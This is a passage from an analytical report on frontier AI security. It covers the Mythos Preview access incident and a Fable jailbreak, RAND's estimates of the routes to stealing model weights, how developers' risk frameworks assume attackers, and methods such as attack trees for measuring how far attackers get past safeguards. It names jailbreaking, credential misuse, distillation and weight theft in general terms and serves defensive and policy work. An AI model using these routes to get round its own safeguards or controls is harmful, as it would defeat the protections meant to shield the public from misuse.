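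Both incidents became public for unusual reasons. A member of the forum group talked to a reporter and gave a demonstration. A criminal or spy with the same access would have kept quiet, and the public might never have learned of it. The Fable bypass became widely known because the government acted on it. Few people have heard of the other potential jailbreaks that had been reported to Anthropic by June 12, all of which the company considered harmless or minor.

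The two cases therefore aren't enough to estimate a rate for either kind of failure. A rate for unauthorised entry would require knowing how many people hold credentials for restricted models and how many have shared or lost them. A rate for jailbreaks would require the number of attempts as well as successes, and Fable's first three days are too short a period to estimate either.

The cases also do not show that Anthropic is less secure than its competitors. Anthropic had described Mythos as exceptionally dangerous, which gave outsiders a reason to look for a way in and reporters a reason to write about it. A competitor with weaker controls and less publicity could have had more incidents without any being reported.

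## Expert assessments of weight theft

Unlike the forum group that used Mythos Preview, someone who steals a model's weights doesn't depend on the developer's servers. There appears to be no publicly confirmed theft of a leading closed model's weights, so most of what is known about the risk comes from security experts' judgement.

### What a thief gains and still needs

A developer can't take back a stolen copy of a model's weights. The thief can run the model without the developer's filters, monitoring or account checks, and can cheaply remove its refusals by fine-tuning.

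The thief still needs hardware and the skill to run the model on it. They also need to know the model's architecture, though they may be able to infer it from the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research institute RAND, estimates that running a leading model costs less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens. Training one costs far more, and the report cites $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra. But the machines needed to run a large model can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Solaiman and colleagues' estimates. That price would stop many individuals but not a state or a well-funded criminal group.

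The value of stolen weights depends on what the thief plans to do with them. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short and admittedly hasty blog post, Banerjee doubts that a thief could make money by selling public access, because the original developer could run the model more cheaply. A thief would also learn little from the weights about how the developer trained the model. Banerjee sees more value in removing the safeguards so that the model can be misused, or in stealing an unreleased model that speeds up AI research. Stealing a model that is already on sale gains the thief less if freely downloadable models are only a few months behind.

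### How RAND made its estimates

RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at leading AI companies and six in government national security. It collected possible methods of stealing weights and searched for real attacks of each kind on any digital system. The final list has 38 methods, each included because there was public evidence of such an attack, because most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or because several experts reported cases that were not public.

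The experts then estimated how likely a single operation was to succeed on each route, for five classes of attacker. Scores ran from 1 (a chance of up to 20%) to 5 (more than 80%), in steps of 20 percentage points. RAND revised the scores over several rounds and held workshops where experts could debate them. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the routes, and the published scores are rough averages.

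Nevo and colleagues define each class by the people, time and money behind an operation, and each security level (SL) by the class it should stop. The fourth column below shows the number of routes that scored 4 or 5, which means a chance of success above 60%.

| Attackers | Resources for one operation | Level that should stop them | Routes with a chance above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 | 0 of 38 |
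| Individual professional hackers | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 | 2 |
| Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but more access | SL3 | 13 |
| State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies in ordinary operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | SL4 | 18 |
| The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 | 29 |

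RAND counted an attack as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if other steps remained. It also assumed the target was an average technology company with basic security, except where a route involves beating a particular defence. These estimates are therefore not the chances of stealing a leading model. A leading AI company should be harder to attack, but it also attracts more attackers.

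### The 38 routes

The routes fall into nine groups:

| Type of route | Number of routes | Above 60% for crime syndicates or insiders | Above 60% for top-priority state operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Misusing passwords and other credentials | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Bypassing the main security system, for example through a less protected copy | 3 | 0 | 2 |
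| AI-specific attacks, including distillation | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Eavesdropping and reaching isolated networks | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Physical access, up to armed break-ins | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| Attacks through suppliers | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Recruiting, pressuring or planting people | 5 | 2 | 5 |

Sixteen routes are above 60% for top-priority state operations but not for crime syndicates or insiders, and seven of them involve physical access or human sources. A company that improves only its software security would therefore remain exposed to much of what a determined state can do. Nevo and colleagues also warn that strength against one type of attack doesn't make up for weakness against another, because an attacker may need only one route.

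Carlini and colleagues recovered a model's final layer through an API, which is a partial case of what RAND calls model extraction. RAND rated full extraction unlikely for all attackers except the most capable states, which it gave a 40% to 60% chance of success.

### What the security levels promise

A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart its class of attacker, or most of that class's operations. The SL5 definition requires only that someone could plausibly claim this. RAND also lists the measures it thinks each level needs, such as two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

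Stopping most operations may not be enough if there are many of them. RAND estimates that the leading states can each run more than 100 ordinary operations a year. If 20 such operations target a company's weights over several years, and its security has a 95% chance of stopping each one, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%, assuming the outcomes are independent.

In 2024, RAND judged that no developer could yet achieve SL5, which means protecting an internet-connected model against the most capable states. It thought the necessary measures might take five years to develop.

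### Proposed protections

RAND recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems and letting fewer people access the weights. Some of its experts thought the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens. Others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Letting researchers use the weights through restricted software that prevents copying resolves part of the disagreement.

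Developers can also limit how much data leaves the systems that hold the weights. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, while its answers are mostly short texts. If a system could send out only one gigabyte a day, copying a one-terabyte model would take 1,000 days. Research from January 2026 found that compression makes stealing weights considerably easier, so a limit based on the full-size model may protect much less than it appears to. RAND's experts were already divided on such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would fail to stop theft and would seriously disrupt legitimate use.

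RAND's experts agreed far more about confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect data while a processor is working on it. Even someone who controls the rest of the machine should be unable to read the weights. The experts saw it as a major improvement, although it was not ready for commercial use in mid-2024.

Checks on insiders include vetting staff, monitoring what they do with the weights and requiring two people to approve sensitive operations. These measures can also stop an outsider who has taken over an employee's account. They reduce trust and slow work down, and the experts argued most about the measures at SL4 and SL5 that would hurt productivity and company culture.

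### Work since 2024

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of requirements for SL5, the highest security level. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project whose contributors include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. The draft concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware.

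Under the draft, a developer would keep the weights in enclaves within a network with no outside connections. Only tested and approved software could run there, and a physical limit would restrict outgoing data. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted storage devices. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make training one model across distant data centres infeasible.

The isolated network is for training, research and internal use, so the draft does not explain how to sell access to the same model to millions of people over the internet at SL5. The draft's main use case is a company close to automating AI research, which might gain more from using its best models internally than from selling access to them.

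The necessary hardware is also incomplete. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell processors still rely on the host computer for part of their protection, and vendors don't claim that their commercial products withstand physical attacks. The group doesn't know whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help.

Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level. For *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts ranked the field's priorities by importance. They ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI first, confidential computing fourth, and tamper-proof hardware for storing weights eighth.

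RAND has also extended its five levels to the techniques behind the models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 ways these techniques can leak. A technique may be simple enough to explain in a conversation, so a developer can't protect it by securing a few servers or limiting outgoing data. A competitor who learns a technique still has to train a model, whereas someone with stolen weights doesn't.

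### Leaks, thefts and a prosecution

RAND counts one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of the time leaked permanently. One is the 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA. In the other, the head of Mistral confirmed in January 2024 that a model reportedly close to GPT-4 in performance had leaked.

In another incident, a hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026). No one has reported that the hacker took any weights.

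The best-known prosecution is of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer. Voice of America's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, and downloaded it to a personal computer in December 2023. Prosecutors said the material described the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large models, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), but neither report mentions weights.

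In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, the judge threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding intended or knew that the thefts would benefit the Chinese government. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that the trade secret convictions stand and that Ding is appealing. In October, the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities, including a company Ding founded.

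The judge called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Yet Ding collected documents for almost a year and still worked at Google eight months later. This supports the experts' concern about insiders, since a more careful one might do better. But 2,000 pages are a tiny fraction of the size of a leading model's weights, so an employee who tried to take weights the same way would be easier to notice.

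### What companies disclose about their security

Companies don't appear to publish which of RAND's security levels they have reached. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, a co-lead of the SL5 Task Force said this was "not publicly stated anywhere". The speaker estimated that most leading developers had just about finished SL2 and were working towards a solid SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts leading developers at roughly SL3.

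IAPS's *After Mythos* (2026) is more pessimistic, and considers most leading companies vulnerable to highly capable criminals as well as states, which would put them below SL3. All three estimates come from outsiders, and none comes with a published audit. The task force works with companies' security staff, so its co-lead may have had better information than most, but also had a reason to stress how much the companies still needed to improve.

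If the estimates are right, most leading developers could not reliably stop a foreign intelligence agency's ordinary operations, let alone its top-priority ones. By definition, SL3 does not require protection against either. Companies' risk policies often specify which attackers a model should be secure against, but RAND noted in 2024 that they did not yet contain concrete plans for achieving that security. Companies have a legitimate reason to keep some details private, because a full description of their defences would help attackers. An independent auditor could confirm a company's security level without revealing how the company reached it.

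### How far to trust the experts

Many of the national security specialists RAND consulted said that the vast majority of well-funded state operations they knew of had never become public. Estimates based only on published cases would therefore be too low. But readers can't check whether the secret cases resemble an attack on an AI company.

The experts largely agreed about amateurs, criminals and ordinary hacking. They disagreed much more about states, physical attacks, suppliers and human sources. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top state's highest-priority operation. RAND's averages for states don't show this range. Its count of the routes open only to states also varies, from about a dozen in the summary to eight in the main text and nine based on the scores.

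Some of the experts also have a financial interest. Dan Lahav, one of the leaders of the 2024 study, co-founded Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers. Gekker and colleagues disclose that their recommendations could expand Irregular's market, and they had independent reviewers check for bias. AI companies' staff may have the opposite incentive, because their employers would have to pay for stricter security.

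The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened. A thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place, so the victim may not notice. A company that does find out may keep quiet to protect its reputation. Banerjee points out that a state that stole weights would also have reasons to keep quiet, since exposure would damage its diplomatic relations and lead developers to tighten their security. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 50% chance that someone has stolen a leading model's weights, and that one such theft in five would become public. Hearing of none should lower the expert's estimate only to 44%.

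Events since 2024 partly test two of RAND's scores. RAND gave crime syndicates and industrial spies a 20% to 40% chance of succeeding through distillation. Anthropic has since accused seven Chinese companies of distilling Claude, some on a very large scale. The score looks too low if success means only collecting the outputs, but it may have been about right if the copy has to come close to the original. RAND had warned that the AI-specific routes could change very quickly.

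The other score is for finding and exploiting previously unknown software flaws, which RAND gave amateurs at most a 20% chance of doing. In 2026, Anthropic engineers with no formal security training got working exploits from Mythos Preview overnight, so an amateur with a similar model could probably do better than RAND assumed. Defenders use the same models to find and fix flaws, and nobody has published revised scores that account for both effects. Until then, RAND's ranking of attackers is more dependable than its percentages, particularly for the weaker classes of attacker.

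Better records of real incidents would improve these estimates. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a trusted system for sharing incident reports among developers and governments as the second most important task in AI security. Such a system would cover only the thefts that victims had noticed, but with it the experts could compare their scores with cases that companies now keep private.

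## What risk frameworks assume about attackers

A risk framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous and how it will protect a model that has them. How much protection is enough depends on who might attack and how much access they could get, so every framework rests on assumptions about effective access. Five texts matter most for the leading Western developers:

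- Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026.
- OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, dates from April 15, 2025. OpenAI does not appear to have published a later version.
- Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, dates from April 17, 2026.
- The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, from July 10, 2025, is part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.
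- California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, has been in force since January 2026.

The companies wrote the first three voluntarily. The EU Code is also voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says it is meant to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission can demand information, access to models or recalls from August 2, 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

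Under SB 53, developers write their own frameworks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets both SB 53 and the EU Code. OpenAI (2026) still calls the older Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | EU Code | SB 53, as OpenAI applies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
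| Which attackers are in scope? | Individuals and small teams for known weapons, well-funded teams for new ones, states and insiders once AI automates research | Novices for known biological and chemical threats, experts for new ones; unspecified outsiders and insiders for theft | People with low to medium resources for weapons; insiders and well-funded non-state groups for theft | Non-state outsiders, insiders and anyone else the developer expects | Novices, small organisations and experts, depending on the risk tier |
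| In what state is the model tested? | Not fixed | Almost never refuses; fine-tuned if the weights will be public | Assessed as if it had no safeguards, with added tools and computing power | Risks compared with safeguards in place and with abilities fully drawn out | Not fixed |
| Do fraud, resale and distillation count? | Not named as risks | False accounts do; resale and distillation are not named | User checks are a possible safeguard; resale and distillation are not named | Unauthorised access does; the commitments do not name resale or distillation | Not named |
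| Does protection against weight theft rise with capability? | Yes, up to roughly SL4 | Yes, with one set of controls from the "High" threshold | Yes, from "SL2+" to SL4 | Yes, towards a goal the developer sets | General controls, not tied to tiers |
| What prompts a new assessment? | A significantly more capable model; otherwise a report every 3 to 6 months | A new leading model, a fine-tuning service, a release of weights, or signs that safeguards are failing | A material gain in capability; incidents may also prompt one | Anything that seriously undermines the earlier reasoning, including near misses | An updated model, or reason to think its risks have changed |

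### Which attackers count

Anthropic's policy makes recommendations for the whole industry. If a model can help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, its developer should show that "individual users and relatively small teams" won't become much more dangerous through the product or through stolen weights. If a model could stand in for the few experts able to develop new weapons, the developer should plan for teams with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. Once models can automate AI research, the developer should also plan for teams backed by leading states and for malicious insiders, including the chief executive.

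Anthropic expects to meet the recommendation on known weapons but gives no guarantee, and it does not commit to following the full set of recommendations on its own. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised in its stricter early policy to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with narrower ones that depend on what competitors do. It argued that if only careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

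Google DeepMind recommends a security level of "2+" for models that could greatly help with weapons or cyberattacks. This is RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-funded non-state groups. For weapons, the company reasons that the people who would gain most from such a model have few resources, so they probably couldn't steal it.

That argument works only if the thief and the user are the same person. A capable group could steal the weights and then sell or publish them. After Meta's LLaMA leaked in 2023, anyone with the right hardware could run it, whether or not they had the skills to steal it themselves.

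Anthropic made a similar argument in May 2025, when it stopped requiring its ASL-3 security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders. The standard applies to models that might help with known weapons. The company was worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and it thought a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to cause this. It may well be right about the likelihood, but it could not patch a stolen copy the way it can patch a jailbreak on its own servers.

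The minimum harm a framework covers also affects which attackers matter. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In the document it wrote for SB 53 and the EU Code, the risks include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. An attacker needs far less help to kill 50 people than to kill thousands, so the capability thresholds in that document should be lower. Yet OpenAI's thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks barely differ between the two documents.

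### Testing the model and testing its safeguards

A developer needs to know both what a model could do for an attacker who faced no safeguards and how many attackers could get past its safeguards. The frameworks give much more detail about the first.

OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, using the strongest settings and the best tools available. Because people keep finding better ways to use a finished model, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what attackers might get from it. It also adapts the test to the access it expects to grant. If it plans to publish the weights, it fine-tunes the model, as it did with gpt-oss-120b.

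OpenAI's text is less clear about models that customers fine-tune on OpenAI's servers. Offering such a service is one of the triggers for a new assessment, but the text mentions fine-tuning as a test method only in its example about public weights. Murphy and colleagues found that customers of these services could remove nearly all of a model's refusals, so an attacker may get much the same access through hosted fine-tuning as through public weights.

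Google DeepMind first assesses a model's "inherent" risk, without safeguards, and then its "residual" risk, with safeguards in place. It accepts that outsiders may try much harder than its own testers to draw out a model's abilities, so it wants conservative tests. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than Google.

Anthropic used to have fixed rules, such as using 1% of a model's computing budget to draw out its abilities. In 2024 it replaced them with a general requirement to match the effort adversaries would probably make. Under the current policy, each Risk Report, a regular public assessment of the company's models, describes the tests and their results.

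The EU Code requires safeguards to be robust against attacks such as jailbreaks and harmful fine-tuning. Developers must also compare the risks a model poses with its safeguards in place to the risks it poses when its capabilities are fully elicited. This comes closest to comparing granted and effective access, but most real attackers fall between the two cases. For example, an attacker whose jailbreak works on a third of requests faces a partly protected model.

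OpenAI no longer tests its safeguards by rerunning its capability tests on the protected model, a method it now calls flawed. A protected model may refuse a plain test question and still answer a disguised one. OpenAI suggests other measurements, including how often red-teamers succeed with given resources, how long the company takes to fix a known jailbreak and how many accounts a tester can open without detection.

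These are all measures of effective access, but OpenAI presents them as illustrations and sets no general thresholds for passing. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the sections on safeguards barely address the level of assurance, which makes the document in substance "not much of a commitment". If OpenAI found that an expert needs seven hours to break a model, it would have no published rule for deciding whether that is enough.

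### Copying falls outside the policies

None of the three companies names resale or outsiders' distillation among the risks its framework must cover. Until October 2024, Anthropic's security standard for less dangerous models included protection against distillation. The company dropped this because those models had not reached dangerous capability thresholds, but said distillation was still a concern for more capable ones. Its July 2026 policy mentions distillation only in the list of past changes.

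By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that a model distilled from a leading one can help people acquire dangerous capabilities. If so, a large distillation campaign can produce a model with some of Claude's abilities but without its filters. Anthropic's recommendations cover harm through its products and through stolen weights. Distillation uses the product, but the harm would come later, from someone else's model, and Anthropic's policy gives no method for assessing that harm.

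The company does use bans, identity checks and classifiers against copiers, but its framework doesn't mention copying. It therefore has no published standard for how much copying is too much, and it could call a model's risks acceptable in a Risk Report without accounting for the copies.

OpenAI comes closer to covering account fraud. It lists checks to stop banned users from returning in large numbers, and it tests how many accounts someone can open undetected. Applying this test to the resale market could show what it costs to run thousands of accounts.

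### What prompts a second look

Most triggers for a new assessment are changes the developer makes. Anthropic publishes a separate risk analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and Google DeepMind reassesses when a new version has meaningful new abilities. OpenAI also reassesses when it widens access, for instance by publishing weights.

Attackers can gain access without any such change. OpenAI promises to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they aren't working as expected, and Google DeepMind may revise its assessment after an incident. Anthropic's policy doesn't require a new analysis after a major jailbreak. The company could discuss the jailbreak in its next Risk Report, up to six months later.

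The EU Code has the broadest trigger for updating a report. Before releasing a model, a developer must describe the foreseeable conditions under which its case for safety would fail, and it must update its report if one of them occurs. Serious incidents and near misses also trigger an update, even if they happen at another company with a similar model. For example, when Zhipu moved from Fable 5 to another American company's model, both American companies learned something about how their safeguards compared. Under the Code, a near miss at one might have required the other to reassess its model, if it heard about the near miss.

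The Code also requires developers to send the EU's AI Office a first report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of its weights.

### From a test result to a release: Astra

OpenAI's Astra is a recent example of how a company moves from a capability result to a decision about safeguards. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its framework. After 25 days of further tests, it rated Astra Critical, the first of its models to receive that rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

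Under the Preparedness Framework, the company then has to decide whether its safeguards are sufficient. Some steps measure effective access, while others assume it:

1. OpenAI measures the model's abilities using a version that rarely refuses. The result describes an attacker who has already got past the refusals.
2. Staff identify the plausible ways in which someone could use those abilities to cause severe harm. This is a judgement, and a route they leave out gets no safeguard.
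3. For each safeguard, staff choose a test and a pass mark. Red-teaming measures how far the testers got, but OpenAI has to assume that real attackers won't do much better.
4. Audits and simulated break-ins test the protection of the weights. They can find weaknesses, but whether a state could steal the model remains a matter of expert judgement.
5. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, judges whether the remaining risk is low enough. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision. The board's safety committee can review it, and the board can reverse it.

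Measurement is therefore strongest at the beginning, and the final decision combines test results with assumptions about who will attack and by which routes. OpenAI partly recognises this, since its reports on safeguards must include their limitations and an estimate of the remaining risk.

OpenAI wrote that Astra needed stronger safeguards both during development and before release, but the April 2025 framework doesn't define the standard those safeguards had to meet. The framework commits OpenAI to halting development of a Critical model until the company has specified a suitable standard. OpenAI expected to update the text before any model reached that level.

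OpenAI decided to restrict Astra's strongest cyber tools, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). It also warned that the general version's safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse and might interrupt long tasks unrelated to security. Users of ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, may get a chance to review the flagged action, but in the API, the task stops.

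### Vetted users with fewer safeguards

Restrictions like these hinder defenders, who need a model to find flaws and test exploits. Companies therefore apply fewer safeguards to some vetted users, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5. The frameworks allow this but require a different kind of evidence for it.

Since 2024, Anthropic has required intensive red-teaming for models it offers to the general public, but for sufficiently trusted users it accepted access controls and monitoring instead. Its current policy still lists classifier exemptions for trusted users among the company's protections. Google DeepMind may skip its capability assessment for low-risk releases, such as a release to a few trusted testers, if its reviewers accept the remaining risk.

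OpenAI calls its version "trust-based access". To rely on it, the company must claim that the people who gain access to the model will not use it to cause severe harm. It can support the claim with identity checks, existing customer relationships and special usage rules. The only test it lists is to widen access gradually and watch for abuse.

Vetting provides evidence only about the people a company approves, but the claim covers everyone who gains access, including people who use an approved person's credentials. The forum group that reportedly used Mythos Preview got in partly with a contractor's credentials, and its requests were harmless, so they might not have looked like abuse.

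Vetting can still reduce risk a great deal. A few hundred identified professionals with jobs and reputations to lose are less likely to attack a hospital than an anonymous public of millions. But a vetted user's stolen login is more useful to an attacker than an ordinary one, so the number of approved users is a poor measure of the risk unless the company also knows how well they protect their accounts.

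### What evaluators get and what attackers can reach

The EU Code has the most detailed rules on access for outside evaluators. After releasing a model, a developer must give an adequate number of evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market, to that version's reasoning traces if available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer may not train its models on the evaluators' tests without permission or retaliate against them for publishing. It can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. The developer doesn't have to provide this access if it can show the model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model.

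A developer could satisfy these rules through an API, so evaluators might get only what Charnock and colleagues call AL1, though to a model with some safeguards removed. In one respect, that is more than most attackers have, since they would have to defeat those safeguards themselves.

In other respects, attackers can get more access than evaluators. A fine-tuning customer can change a hosted model's behaviour, but the Code's rules on outside access after release don't guarantee evaluators that ability. People copying models have used large networks of accounts, bought other people's transcripts and combined models from several companies. An evaluator with one authorised account can measure what the model does, but not how easily an attacker could replace a banned account or buy access from a reseller.

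The companies promise less than the Code requires. OpenAI's framework provides for independent tests if OpenAI thinks a release needs deeper study and such tests are available and feasible. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review if a Risk Report covers a model that can automate AI research and the report's public version leaves out information important for judging the risk. The trust that helps govern Anthropic can also request a review. These reviewers assess the company's report and reasoning rather than attacking the model themselves.

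The US government also tests models before release. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days in advance. That is at most about 21 working days, which is close to the 20 that Charnock and colleagues recommend and more than SecureBio had with GPT-6.2 Astra.

The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 under export controls the same month. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) therefore describes the arrangement as a licensing system in practice. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders can't easily tell whether government testers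 may fine-tune the models or switch off their filters, or what test result would lead officials to ask for a delay.

### Intended deployment or worst case

Critics argue that the frameworks rate the deployment a company intends, when they should rate the access attackers can get. Parts of the frameworks support this criticism. OpenAI matches its tests to "expected access", and Google DeepMind counts a small, private release as a reason to expect less risk. Mythos Preview was also a small, private release. Murphy and colleagues go furthest, advising that tunable models be assessed as if they had no safeguards.

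*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 update, welcomes the update's higher security standard but criticises the framework for still relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability. A company that wants to release a model has a reason to make assumptions about attackers that favour release, and outsiders usually can't check them.

Developers can reply that assuming full access for every attacker would overstate the risk. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model and its safeguards stop 990 of them. An assessment that assumes all 1,000 have full access would overstate the number of successful attackers a hundredfold. It would also treat a well-protected hosted model like one that anyone can download, so building better safeguards would not improve a company's assessment.

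Overstating the risk also does harm. Google DeepMind argues that security above SL2+ is probably not justified for models that greatly help with cyberattacks, partly because of "costs to innovation" and because defenders can automate their work too. A rule that blocked every model with dangerous abilities would also have kept Mythos Preview from defenders such as Mozilla.

Developers can also argue that their model adds little marginal risk when a competitor already offers a similar model with weaker safeguards. All three frameworks leave room for this argument, and the EU Code exempts a model from its security commitment if a more capable one is available for download. But if each company uses the others as its baseline, safeguards could weaken towards the lowest level among them.

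OpenAI tries to prevent this by lowering its requirements only if the change doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, it announces the change, and its safeguards remain stronger than the competitor's. Anthropic requires approval from its board and its trust when the argument plays a major role in a decision. Google DeepMind lists competitors' models as a factor in its assessment but sets no comparable conditions.

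Developers and their critics disagree less about capability tests than about safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind already assess a model's capabilities as if an attacker had bypassed its safeguards. The critics have a stronger case about the later judgement that the safeguards are sufficient, because it depends on how many attackers get through and which routes they use. Developers don't have to assume that every attacker succeeds, but their frameworks give them too little reason to find out how many do.

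## Ways to measure effective access

Developers can use several methods to estimate how many attackers get past their safeguards and how far they get. The simplest is to measure a model's average score under attack. MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, measures how far a model's safety score drops when testers use jailbreaks, and found that the score fell for all 39 models it tested. This measure helps compare models, but it doesn't cover who could carry out the attacks or how much they would cost.

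Four other methods take more account of the attacker:

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Intended users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack tree | The known routes to a goal, with the cost of each step | The cheapest route | Security engineers deciding what to strengthen next |
| Attacker profile | An attacker's skills, knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time | A description of the attacker that a test should imitate | Evaluators planning a test, and developers deciding whether to publish weights |
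| Safety case for misuse safeguards | Red-teamers' results, capability tests and experts' estimates about attackers | Expected harm per year, and an argument that it stays below a limit | Developers deciding whether to release or restrict a model |
| Jailbreak severity scale | Scores for one jailbreak on four axes | A level from 0 to 4 | Developers sorting reports of jailbreaks, and the officials they inform |

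### Attack trees

An attack tree is a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it underneath. The security specialist Bruce Schneier popularised the method in 1999. The analyst breaks each route into steps, estimates the cost of each step, and adds these up to get the cost of the route. An attacker with several routes to the same goal can take the cheapest.

Suppose a developer offers a public model with cyber safeguards and a version without them for vetted defenders, like Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. An attacker wants the model's full hacking abilities and has three routes, with costs invented for this example:

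- Jailbreak the public version: $200 for accounts and $14,800 to find a jailbreak, or $15,000 in total.
- Use a vetted defender's account: $2,000 for the password and $3,000 to get past a second identity check, or $5,000 in total.
- Steal the weights: $49.7 million for the theft and $300,000 for hardware, or $50 million in total.

The second route is the cheapest at $5,000, so doubling the cost of finding a jailbreak would not change the lowest cost of access. If a better identity check raised the cost of that step from $3,000 to $30,000, the second route would cost $32,000 and the jailbreak would become the cheapest route at $15,000. Further spending on identity checks would then be wasted until the developer also made jailbreaks more expensive.

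Huang, Halak and Kang's *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) found a similar pattern in five open-source AI projects. It graded the projects' security controls and calculated how feasible various known attacks were, then recalculated the results as if some of the controls had the highest grade. One project's overall risk score fell from 324 to 266, but its worst-case risk stayed the same because the most feasible attacks depended on controls whose grades had not changed. A developer that reports only an average could therefore show steady progress without strengthening its weakest point.

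Each step needs an estimate of the time and expertise it takes, as well as its cost, because a route that is cheap for someone with the right skills may be unusable for everyone else. Given a description of a particular attacker, the analyst can then remove the routes that attacker couldn't use.

### Attacker profiles

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the subject, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time horizon. Each attribute has several tiers, based on research on terrorism, biosecurity and cybersecurity. Zhang wrote the paper as a master's project at Tsinghua University, mainly for developers who publish weights and can't take them back.

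People, time and money mostly rise together across RAND's five classes of attacker, but Zhang's attributes can vary separately. A biologist with $5,000 and a criminal group with $1 million but no biologist would need different kinds of help from a model, and a single scale from weak to strong would hide that difference.

This flexibility allows more profiles than any evaluator could test. If each of the six attributes had four tiers, there would be 4,096 possible profiles, so someone still has to choose the few that matter. The six attributes also leave out the attacker's aim, which determines which abilities the attacker needs and whether one success is enough. A profile therefore also needs to state the aim, such as extortion, espionage or mass killing.

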